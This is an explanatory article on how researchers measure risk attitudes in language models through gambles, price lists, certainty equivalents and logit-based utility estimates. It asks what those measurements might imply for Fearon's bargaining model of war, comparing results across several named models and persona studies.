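# Risk attitudes measured in language models and what they imply for conflict

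## Lotteries, utility curves and the bargaining model of war

A risk attitude is a disposition to accept or avoid uncertain outcomes when a surer one is available. Economists measure it in people by offering them gambles and fixed payments and recording which they choose. Researchers now give the same choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies increasingly use these models for tasks with little supervision. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) expect any system that acts under uncertainty to have a risk attitude, and ask what that attitude should be.

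Political scientists also use risk attitudes in the bargaining theory of war, where two parties can either divide something they dispute or fight over it. Fighting is a gamble that brings losses whoever wins, so each party's attitude to risk helps determine whether both would prefer some division to war. If language models come to negotiate for people, or to advise them in a crisis, their risk attitudes might matter in the same way. Whether attitudes measured on gambles for money carry over to such disputes is a separate, harder question.

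### One gamble

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 40 dollars and a fair coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The flip is a *lottery*, an option that pays different amounts with stated probabilities. Its *expected value* is the average of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Here that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars.

An agent that cared only about expected value would take the flip, but many people take the sure 40 dollars. We can measure how strongly someone leans that way by varying the sure amount until they find it exactly as good as the flip. That amount is the *certainty equivalent* of the lottery. If it is 40 dollars, the person is willing to give up 10 dollars of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. This difference between the expected value and the certainty equivalent is the *risk premium*.

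A *risk-averse* agent has a certainty equivalent below 50 dollars for this flip, so its risk premium is positive. A *risk-neutral* agent has a certainty equivalent of 50 dollars and a premium of zero. A *risk-acceptant* agent (economists often write "risk-seeking" or "risk-loving") might want 60 dollars to give up the flip, which makes its premium minus 10 dollars.

Someone who takes the sure 40 is risk-averse, because the flip is worth at most 40 to them, which is less than its expected value. Someone who takes the flip may also be risk-averse, since the choice shows only that the flip is worth at least 40 to them. A person who values it at 45, for example, would take the flip and still be risk-averse.

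### Curved utility, and dislike of risk as such

The textbook account of such choices is expected utility theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. If zero dollars has utility 0, 40 dollars has utility 5 and 100 dollars has utility 10, the flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 40 dollars. The first 40 dollars add as much utility as the next 60, so the curve flattens as the amount of money grows. A flattening (concave) curve represents risk aversion, a straight line represents risk neutrality, and a steepening (convex) curve represents risk acceptance.

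John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms of consistency, some utility function represents them. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a dispute over whether the function measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient summary of choices. For a language model, the second reading is probably safer to start with, because it doesn't require the model to want dollars. But the model's choices must still be consistent enough for a utility function to exist, which can't be assumed.

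One useful family of curves is *power utility*, in which the utility of an amount x is x to the power r. The agent is risk-averse if r is below 1, neutral if r equals 1, and risk-acceptant if r is above 1. For the coin flip, r = 0.5 gives a certainty equivalent of 25 dollars and r = 2 gives about 71, while a person who is indifferent between the flip and 40 dollars has an r of roughly 0.76. Another family has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which means the risk premium of a given gamble is the same however rich the agent is. CARA is doubtful as a description of people, who generally mind a gamble less the richer they are, but it is convenient for an agent that has no wealth to measure.

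Extending a utility curve from small stakes to large ones can produce absurd results. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility and, at every level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. By Rabin's calibration theorem, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would do that, so the usual conclusion is that people's caution over small sums comes mostly from something other than the curvature of their utility for wealth. If a language model is cautious over small sums, it is therefore risky to interpret that caution as a utility curve and extend the curve to very large stakes.

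The caution might also come from an attitude to risk itself. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the first and are certain to get one at the second. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. In this description, they agree about the food and the odds and differ only in their attitude to risk. A traditional economist would instead explain Kate's caution by her utilities. For many choices the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, but Clatterbuck and her co-authors prefer to keep them separate because two people can behave alike for different reasons.

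Two agents can value the coin flip equally for different reasons. An agent with power utility and r = 0.5 values it at 25 dollars. A second agent values every dollar equally but discounts the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, counting a probability of 0.5 as 0.5 squared. (This is an instance of *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed.) It also values the flip at 25 dollars, or 0.25 × 100. The two agents put the same value on every lottery that pays either a prize or nothing, so an experimenter who offers only such gambles can't tell them apart. If tails pays 36 dollars instead of nothing, the first agent values the flip at 64 dollars and the second at 52. Leaving costs aside, a war in which the winner takes everything is also a prize-or-nothing gamble.

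Some patterns of choice fit no utility curve, as Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a bet with a 0.89 chance of one million, a 0.10 chance of five million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 0.10 chance of five million to a 0.11 chance of one million. In both cases, choosing the option with the five-million prize means exchanging a 0.11 chance of one million for a 0.10 chance of five million, so an expected-utility maximizer who refuses the exchange in the first case must also refuse it in the second.

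Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known theory of how people actually choose, *prospect theory*, in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size (*loss aversion*). They also give equal changes in probability different weights (*probability weighting*). For instance, they pay more to cut a chance of harm from 0.1 to zero than from 0.2 to 0.1.

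### Two parties and a good of size 1

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that fighting harms both sides. In his model, two parties, A and B, can divide a good of size 1, such as a strip of territory, in any proportion. If A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole good. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero.

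If both parties are risk-neutral, the utility of a share is its size. A's expected utility from a war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. This is A's *reservation share*, the share at which it is indifferent between settling and fighting. B expects 1 − p − cB from a war, so it will accept any division that gives A no more than p + cB. Both parties prefer any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to a war. These divisions form the *bargaining range*, whose width is cA + cB, the sum of the two costs.

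With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, A and B each expect 0.40 from war, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60. If A becomes stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to 0.70–0.90 but is still 0.20 wide. In this model, military strength affects how much each side gets but not whether a deal exists.

Fearon illustrates the same point with money. Two people must split 100 dollars, and either can force a fight that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each, so any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off. The costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large cA and cB even if neither expects much damage.

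### Why war is then a puzzle

The bargaining model shows that a leader's expectation of gaining from war isn't enough to explain it, though many explanations of war amount to that claim. Suppose A holds half of the good, its chance of winning is 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.70 from war, well above its present 0.50. But B expects only 0.10 from war and would rather give A another quarter of the good, which would leave B with 0.25 and A with 0.75. Both prefer this to fighting. To explain a war, we have to identify what stopped the two sides from agreeing to such a deal. Fearon raises the same objection to the old argument from anarchy, that wars happen because no world government prevents them. The lack of a government explains why states *can* fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off.

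Fearon finds two answers that hold for rational parties. One is private information together with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A makes a demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If A knows B's costs, it demands exactly p + cB, and B accepts. Now suppose A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with p still 0.5 and A's own cost still 0.1. A demand of 0.50 carries no risk of war, but by Fearon's formula A does best to demand 0.55. B then fights if its cost is under 0.05, which happens one time in four, and A still expects slightly more (0.5125) than it would get by demanding 0.50. A therefore does best by risking war, even though there is always a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting.

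A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because B would claim to have low costs whatever they were, in order to get a smaller demand, and A knows this. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain. Private information about who would win the war, rather than what it would cost, raises further problems when both sides expect to win.

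Fearon's other explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. A rising state would promise its declining neighbour not to exploit its future strength, and the neighbour might accept if the promise could be enforced. Because it can't be, the neighbour may prefer to fight now. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, in large part because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon also accepts that war can result when the parties can't divide a good, such as a throne, but he thinks this rarely explains a war by itself, since they can usually add money or other issues to the deal.

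### What the proof assumes about risk

The claim that a bargaining range always exists assumes that there is some true probability that A would win (even if the parties' estimates of it differ), that the good is divisible, and that both parties are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

The proof uses the last of these assumptions as follows. Suppose each party's utility is scaled so that nothing has utility 0 and the whole good has utility 1. A concave curve between those two points is never below the straight line joining them, so the utility of any share is at least as great as the share itself. If A gets the share p and B gets 1 − p, A's utility is at least p, which is more than the p − cA it expects from war. The same reasoning applies to B. Shares slightly above or below p also give both parties more than they expect from war, so there is a range of shares that both prefer to fighting. If both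 parties were strictly risk-averse, the argument would work even if war were costless, because both would already prefer a sure share to the gamble.

The step fails for a convex curve. A party with r = 2 gets a utility of 0.25 from half the good, less than the 0.40 it expects from a war with even odds and a cost of 0.1. The proof then no longer guarantees that any deal exists, so a measured risk attitude would matter to the theory here.

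Fearon considered the assumption mild. He compares a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler, who will accept a series of gambles whose expected result is the loss of both the state and the regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been. Later theorists have mostly kept the assumption. *Causes of War*, a survey of the field by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), starts from the same costly lottery and concave utility curves, and shows again that a division in proportion to strength is better for both sides than war.

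But the defence is about human leaders, who normally want to keep territory and power. It doesn't obviously extend to a language model, which has no regime to lose. Fearon also cautions that a risk attitude is always an attitude toward amounts of something, so what the assumption means depends on what the parties are bargaining over. For example, someone who is cautious with money may not be cautious with territory.

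### Base models and post-training

Any attitude to risk a language model has comes from training, which has two main stages. In the first, developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question about a coin flip, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam.

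*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers may train it on many examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning). They may also collect people's judgements of which responses are better and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). To make a reasoning model, they reward correct final answers to problems that the model works through at length. *Fine-tuning* is the broader term for any further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, and outsiders can do it too if they have access to the model.

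A measured risk attitude therefore belongs to a particular version of a model. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares base models with instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained ones for this reason. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) examine whether training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more cautious about money.

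## How a risk attitude is inferred from a model's choices

The quickest way to measure a model's attitude to risk is to ask the model. Ouyang and colleagues ask each model about its attitude "as an investor but not a language model Assistant" and let it choose between risk-loving, risk-neutral and risk-averse. They shuffle the order of the answers to help show whether the model understands the question or is just choosing an answer by its place in the list. They then sort the replies into those three classes and a fourth, denial, and compare the percentages.

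A model's description of its own risk attitude gives a label but no risk premium, and it may not match the model's choices. Other instruments therefore have the model make choices or state prices.

### Price lists

The standard test of risk attitude in people is a list of ten choices between two lotteries, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In every row, Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options and rises from 0.1 in the first row to 1 in the last. Option A starts with the higher expected value ($1.64 against $0.48), and B overtakes it in the fifth row ($1.98 against $1.80). A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B, while a risk-averse person stays with A for longer. In the last row, A pays $2.00 for certain and B pays $3.85, so anyone who still chooses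 A has probably misunderstood the task.

The switching row gives a range for r, the exponent of a power utility curve. Someone who chooses A in the first five rows and B from the sixth on has an r between about 0.59 and 0.85, because a person with an r of about 0.85 would be indifferent in the fifth row and a person with an r of about 0.59 would be indifferent in the sixth. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Holt and Laury classified 56–81 percent of their subjects as risk-averse and 6–15 percent as risk-loving, depending on the condition.

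Price lists are easy to give to a model, since each row is a question with two possible answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes several among its fifteen choice instruments. Researchers can show the whole list at once, or they can put each row in a separate conversation so that the model can't use the range of rows as a hint about where to switch.

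Inferring r from the switching row is less reliable. In an experiment with people, *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) found no correlation between the number of safe choices on the Holt–Laury list and the concavity of the subjects' utility. Assuming a power curve raised the proportion of choices classed as risk averse from 30 percent to almost 70. This is another reason to be careful about inferring a utility curve from a model's cautious choices.

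### Certainty equivalents

We can avoid assuming a curve by measuring the certainty equivalent directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) have the model choose between a sure number of play-money tokens and a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. They set the sure amount to each whole number from 5 to 15. They ask each question 50 times, because the model's answer can vary, and record how often it takes the sure amount. They then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the eleven fractions. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which this curve crosses one half.

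If the curve crosses at 8 tokens, the model's risk premium is 2 tokens. On a power curve, this would mean an r of about 0.76, the same as for the person who valued a 100-dollar flip at 40 dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues don't calculate r, because they think earlier studies of language models don't support a single stable utility function.

The ladder's one-token steps limit its precision. The sure amount and the flip have the same expected value at 10 tokens, so a model that takes the flip at 9 and the sure amount at 10 follows expected value perfectly. But the fitted curve gives that model a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral on this ladder.

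A researcher can also ask the model for a price. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble with stated chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The model must reply with a single number. If the chances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the gamble's expected value is $50, and a reply of 45 implies a risk premium of $5.

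This method takes far fewer questions than a ladder, but a single number is harder to interpret. In the example, a reply of 50 could mean that the model is risk neutral or that it is repeating the middle prize. The model also pays the price out of the 100 dollars it would otherwise keep, so the price exactly equals the certainty equivalent only if the model's risk attitude doesn't depend on wealth, as under CARA.

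### Reading utility from a model's internal scores

All these methods work from what a model writes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) instead uses the scores from which the model's answer is drawn, at least for open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

A language model writes one token (here, a unit of text such as a word or a letter) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then gives token i a probability of exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j, where u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the output more random as it rises. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ). At a temperature of 1, a logit gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

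Economists have used this formula for human choices since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden derived it from a *random utility model*, in which each option has a systematic utility plus a random shock and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. In a language model, the logit u_i can serve as token i's systematic utility and the temperature τ can scale its shock ε_i, so that the token's total is u_i + τε_i. The model then chooses token i if ε_j < ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ for every other token j. If the shocks are independent, the probability of this for a given ε_i is the product of the probabilities for each j. Buchanan and Foster average that product over all values of ε_i to get the probability of choosing token i. When the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the softmax.

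This is an advantage over experiments on people, where the economist sees only the choices and must infer the utilities from them. But the equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences, because it holds for every token the model produces, including the next word of a recipe. The logits for "A" and "B" may not behave like the utilities of two investments, so Buchanan and Foster test whether they do before interpreting their estimates.

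### Estimating one number for risk aversion

Their prompt offers two annual portfolios, labelled A and B, and gives the expected return and standard deviation of each. It ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in percent and R is the *second moment*, the average of the squared return. R equals the standard deviation squared plus μ squared. A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return counts, and a negative β means risk acceptance.

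Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30, so its R is 1,000. Another has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, so its R is 125. The riskier portfolio has 5 more points of return and 875 more units of R, so a chooser prefers it if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. A chooser with β = 0.003 picks the riskier portfolio, because its utility is 7.0 and the safer one's is 4.6, but at β = 0.011 the utilities are −1.0 and 3.6, so the chooser picks the safer one.

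Buchanan and Foster estimate β from 680 pairs of portfolios in which neither is better on both μ and R. They regress the logit gap between A and B on the differences in μ and R. The coefficient on μ, called κ, measures how strongly the logits respond to utility. The coefficient on R should equal −κβ, so dividing it by −κ gives β.

Models also tend to favour a label or a position regardless of what it stands for. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster show every pair twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Suppose the logit for A is 2.0 above that for B in the original order and 1.0 below it after the swap. Half the difference between these gaps, (2.0 − (−1.0))/2 = 1.5, comes from the portfolios. The remaining 0.5 of the original gap is a bonus for the label A, which is the same in both orders and so cancels in the subtraction.

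The makers of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude generally don't reveal logits. For these models, Buchanan and Foster use 400 pairs and their mirror images, ask each question 20 times, and estimate β from the frequencies of the answers, as they would with human subjects.

### What they found in twelve models

Every model had a positive β. The last three columns of the table are consistency scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violations.

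| Model | β | Transitivity | Two identical options | Dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
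| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The models also scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity, meaning that whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, they gave it the higher probability. They scored high on transitivity too. A model that preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third nearly always preferred the first to the third, though Claude 4.5 Haiku was noticeably worse at this than the others. Random answers would be unlikely to produce these results.

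The quadratic formula fits the open-weight models well, explaining 89–98 percent of the variation in their logit gaps. The fit varies more among the closed models and is worst for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

### Whether to call it a preference

The models did badly on the other two tests. When A and B were the same portfolio, each label should have received half the probability, but nine of the twelve models put nearly all of it on one label. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows the bias in other choices too. For the seven open-weight models, they counted how often position decided the choice, meaning that the model chose the same position before and after the swap. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of pairs with a tradeoff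 between return and risk, and in 42 percent of pairs with roughly equal utility.

A good score on this test can also mislead. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored best, but its logits respond weakly to everything, including returns. Dividing its average label bonus by κ shows that the label A has the same effect on its choices as about 4.5 percentage points of return. The same calculation gives about 2.2 points for Qwen 3 (14B), which fails the test almost completely.

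The last test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B on both counts. If a portfolio's utility depends only on the portfolio itself, this shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in those odds, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 to about a fifteenfold change. So the utility gap between two portfolios depends partly on the other options available.

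Wording also affects the estimates, at least for some models. When Buchanan and Foster gave the same numbers in a compact table, the β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. Ministral's β, the highest of the twelve, fell from 0.011 to 0.004 under either of two alternative wordings. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Mikaelson and colleagues used a simpler token gamble and found that rewording hardly affects most of the 2026 frontier models they tested.

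Economists define a preference as a ranking that depends on the options, not on their labels or on which irrelevant alternatives appear beside them. The models come close to this when the options are clearly different. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of options is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. β is calculated from those strengths, so the data support the claim that these models are risk-averse in this task much better than they support any exact value of β. The estimator isn't obviously at fault, since it recovered the right value when the researchers trained a model to have a known β.

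A model's choices are also least stable when it is nearly indifferent between the options. This is a problem for bargaining theory, because a reservation share is the share at which a party is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer. A model might reliably reject a terrible settlement and accept a generous one, but the share at which it switches could depend on how the offer is presented.

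### Hypothetical money and one-token answers

The model isn't paid in these experiments and has no use for money. People are usually more cautious when real money is at stake, so hypothetical choices may be a poor guide even to their risk attitudes. But a model doesn't need to want money for its risk attitude to affect how it handles someone else's. Buchanan and Foster are interested in the attitude a model brings to a task when its instructions leave the choice open, and a hypothetical task can reveal that attitude if the model treats real tasks the same way.

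The other reply is to change the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their final number of tokens would determine how much computing hardware they received, or how strongly someone would steer their future responses towards helpfulness. When the tokens belonged to a human, each was worth 10 dollars. These changes produced 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 of them towards the sure amount. The described stakes therefore affect some models' choices, but Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated them as real.

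Another concern is that a forced one-token answer captures only a model's immediate response. Models now often reason at length before they answer, and Buchanan and Foster compare the one-token choice to fast, intuitive thinking in people. The format can also suit a model poorly. Llama 3.1 (70B), for example, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. Buchanan and Foster reply that they are measuring the default a model has before it reasons, and that using a single token makes the link between logits and utility exact.

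In another test, four small models briefly explained their reasoning before choosing. All four remained risk-averse, but β fell by almost half in Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B). The label bias grew in all four. A one-token estimate therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a model behaves when it deliberates.

### Arithmetic that looks like an attitude

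A model that calculates expected values and picks the larger one will appear risk-neutral, even if it has nothing we would call an attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that many newer models do this. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they could see all the sure amounts together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. In some experiments, the prompt includes part of the calculation. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues state the expected value of their dollar gambles.

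The objection is weaker against Buchanan and Foster's result. Their prompt states each portfolio's expected return, so a model that picked the larger number would have a β of zero, and none did. A model might instead be applying the textbook finance rule of trading off return against variance, but that procedure itself contains an attitude to risk.

A party that always maximizes expected value is risk-neutral by definition, so how a model arrives at its choices may not matter for bargaining theory, provided it would choose the same way in a crisis. Calculating expected value requires stated probabilities and payoffs, which lotteries supply but crises rarely do. A model that is risk-neutral in lotteries because it does this calculation may therefore not be risk-neutral in a crisis.

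### Playing the part of a human investor

Models learn from a lot of text about how people behave with money, including the results of experiments like Holt and Laury's. The prompts often encourage them to imitate people as well. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly ask for an investor's answer, and Buchanan and Foster refer to "your annual financial portfolio". The measured attitude might therefore belong to the character the model is playing.

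Researchers can partly test whether a model is just giving the answers it would expect from a person. Mikaelson and colleagues use tokens because tokens have no exchange rate with money and few associations in the training text. They also vary whom the model is choosing for. Five of nine models chose differently when the tokens were for a human rather than themselves, all of them more cautiously. Those five, at least, don't answer every question as they would expect a person to. A model that always plays a cautious investor when asked about portfolios will still invest cautiously, even if the caution isn't its own. But it may not be as cautious when it plays a diplomat or a general.

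Some studies deliberately ask for the role-play. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used surveys in which people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing chose between lotteries. For each respondent, they told GPT-4o and o1-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI) to play a person of the same age, sex, education, income and city. The models answered the same lottery questions three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

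Song and colleagues then fitted a *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA) curve, which is another name for the power curve. Their coefficient is 1 minus the exponent r used above, so zero means risk-neutral and higher values mean more risk aversion.

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
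| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The differences can be large. One Sydney lottery offered an even chance of 0.5 or 20, with an expected value of 10.25. This gamble is worth about 7.3 at the coefficient for real people and about 1.7 at GPT-4o's. Song and colleagues conclude that the models are generally more risk-averse than people, though o1-mini in Hong Kong was an exception. Prompting in Chinese moved the simulated answers even further from the real ones in Hong Kong and Nanjing. For example, GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951.

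These numbers should be kept separate from the estimates of the models' own attitudes. A coefficient of 1.387 describes GPT-4o's imitation of Sydney residents, under a prompt that also told it to focus on comparing expected values. The model may lean cautious under every persona, or it may be wrong about how cautious people are. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving it the same lotteries without a persona, which this design doesn't do.

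Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, also assign personas to models and score them on whether their choices are as cautious as one would expect of each persona. A model scores well by adjusting its caution to suit each persona, so a high score is evidence of skill at imitation but little evidence of what the model would choose without a persona.

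## What attitudes current models show

When not given a persona, most of the newest models choose between simple gambles almost exactly by expected value. The broadest evidence comes from Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They asked nine models from eight companies to choose between even-odds gambles and sure amounts. Some gambles paid abstract tokens, some paid dollars, and others were presented as short stories about a decision, such as which crop to plant in a drought.

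### Twenty tokens or nothing

In the token version described in the previous section, the researchers varied who would get the tokens: the model itself, a human whose preferences the model had to estimate, or another AI system. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens. The last column comes from a separate test with plain dollar gambles and shows roughly what each model would accept instead of a coin flip for $400 or nothing.

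| Model (maker) | For itself | For a human | For another AI | Flip for $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | $165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | $172 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | $185 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | $137 |
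| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | $65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | $123 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | no valid estimate |

On this ladder 9.5 counts as neutral, but a model with that score still takes the sure amount when the gamble ties with it at 10 tokens. The model might be slightly risk-averse, or it might just break ties towards the sure amount. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found the same pattern with small sums in pounds. When the gamble and the sure amount had equal expected value, most of their nine models took the gamble in only 11–38 percent of trials. A ladder of whole tokens can't separate the two explanations, so a score of 9.5 means risk-neutral to within one token.

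By that standard, nearly every model is neutral when it chooses for itself. Seven of the nine are within 0.15 tokens of 9.5, and the other two, Opus 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, are less than one token away.

Choosing for a human makes a bigger difference. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent falls from 9.60 to 7.76 tokens, and those of Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 fall by a little over one token. GPT-5.6 Sol's is the same for all three recipients. Mikaelson and colleagues measure risk premiums from 10 tokens, which gives premiums of 2.24 for Kimi and 2.02 for Opus 5 when the recipient is human. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a premium of half a token, even though its choices fit expected value perfectly. Measuring from 9.5 makes the models easier to compare and gives premiums of 1.74 for Kimi and 1.52 for Opus 5.

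Differences of less than one token need more careful interpretation, because the models were never offered an amount between 9 and 10. Opus 5's score of 9.10 for itself means it took a sure 9 a little less than half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol practically never did. The two models behave differently, but the ladder is too coarse to show how large a premium this represents. The same limit applies to Gemini's drop of 0.4 tokens for a human, and to the finding that Opus 5 is slightly more careful with its own tokens than with another AI's.

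*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that the median participant in a 1992 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman valued an even chance of 100 dollars at 36 dollars. This is equivalent to valuing an even chance of 20 tokens at 7.2 tokens. When told to estimate a human's preferences and choose for them, Kimi and Opus 5 come fairly close to this level of caution, while GPT-5.6 Sol would accept flips that the typical participant would refuse.

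### Ten dollars to ten million

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested higher stakes. In this experiment, a coin flip pays either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranges from 10 dollars to 10 million dollars. The ladder is much finer, with 41 sure amounts spaced 2.5 percent of the expected value apart.

In four of the six models tested, caution grew with the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at 10 dollars, but at 10 million it would give up about 8 percent of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk. This risk premium rose from about 5 percent to about 15 for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Sonnet 5 it rose from 10 percent to 24, so the model would take a sure 7.6 million dollars rather than flip a coin for 5 million or 15 million. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 percent of neutral at every scale.

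No single power curve can describe the four cautious models, because their premiums grow with the stakes, while a power curve gives the same percentage premium at every scale. For this gamble, no power curve with a positive r gives a premium above about 13 percent, which three of the models exceed at 10 million dollars. This makes it hard to justify taking one value of r from a lottery test and using it in the model of war.

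The results also depend on how researchers pose the question. The last column of the first table comes from plain gambles with expected values between 4 and 200 dollars. In these gambles, Llama 4 Maverick values a coin flip for 400 dollars or nothing at only about 123 dollars, well below the risk-neutral value of 200. When the worse outcome of a flip was nothing, Qwen3-8B took the sure amount at every step of the ladder, even the lowest. These results may differ from those of the large-stakes experiment because the prompt for that experiment includes the gamble's expected value.

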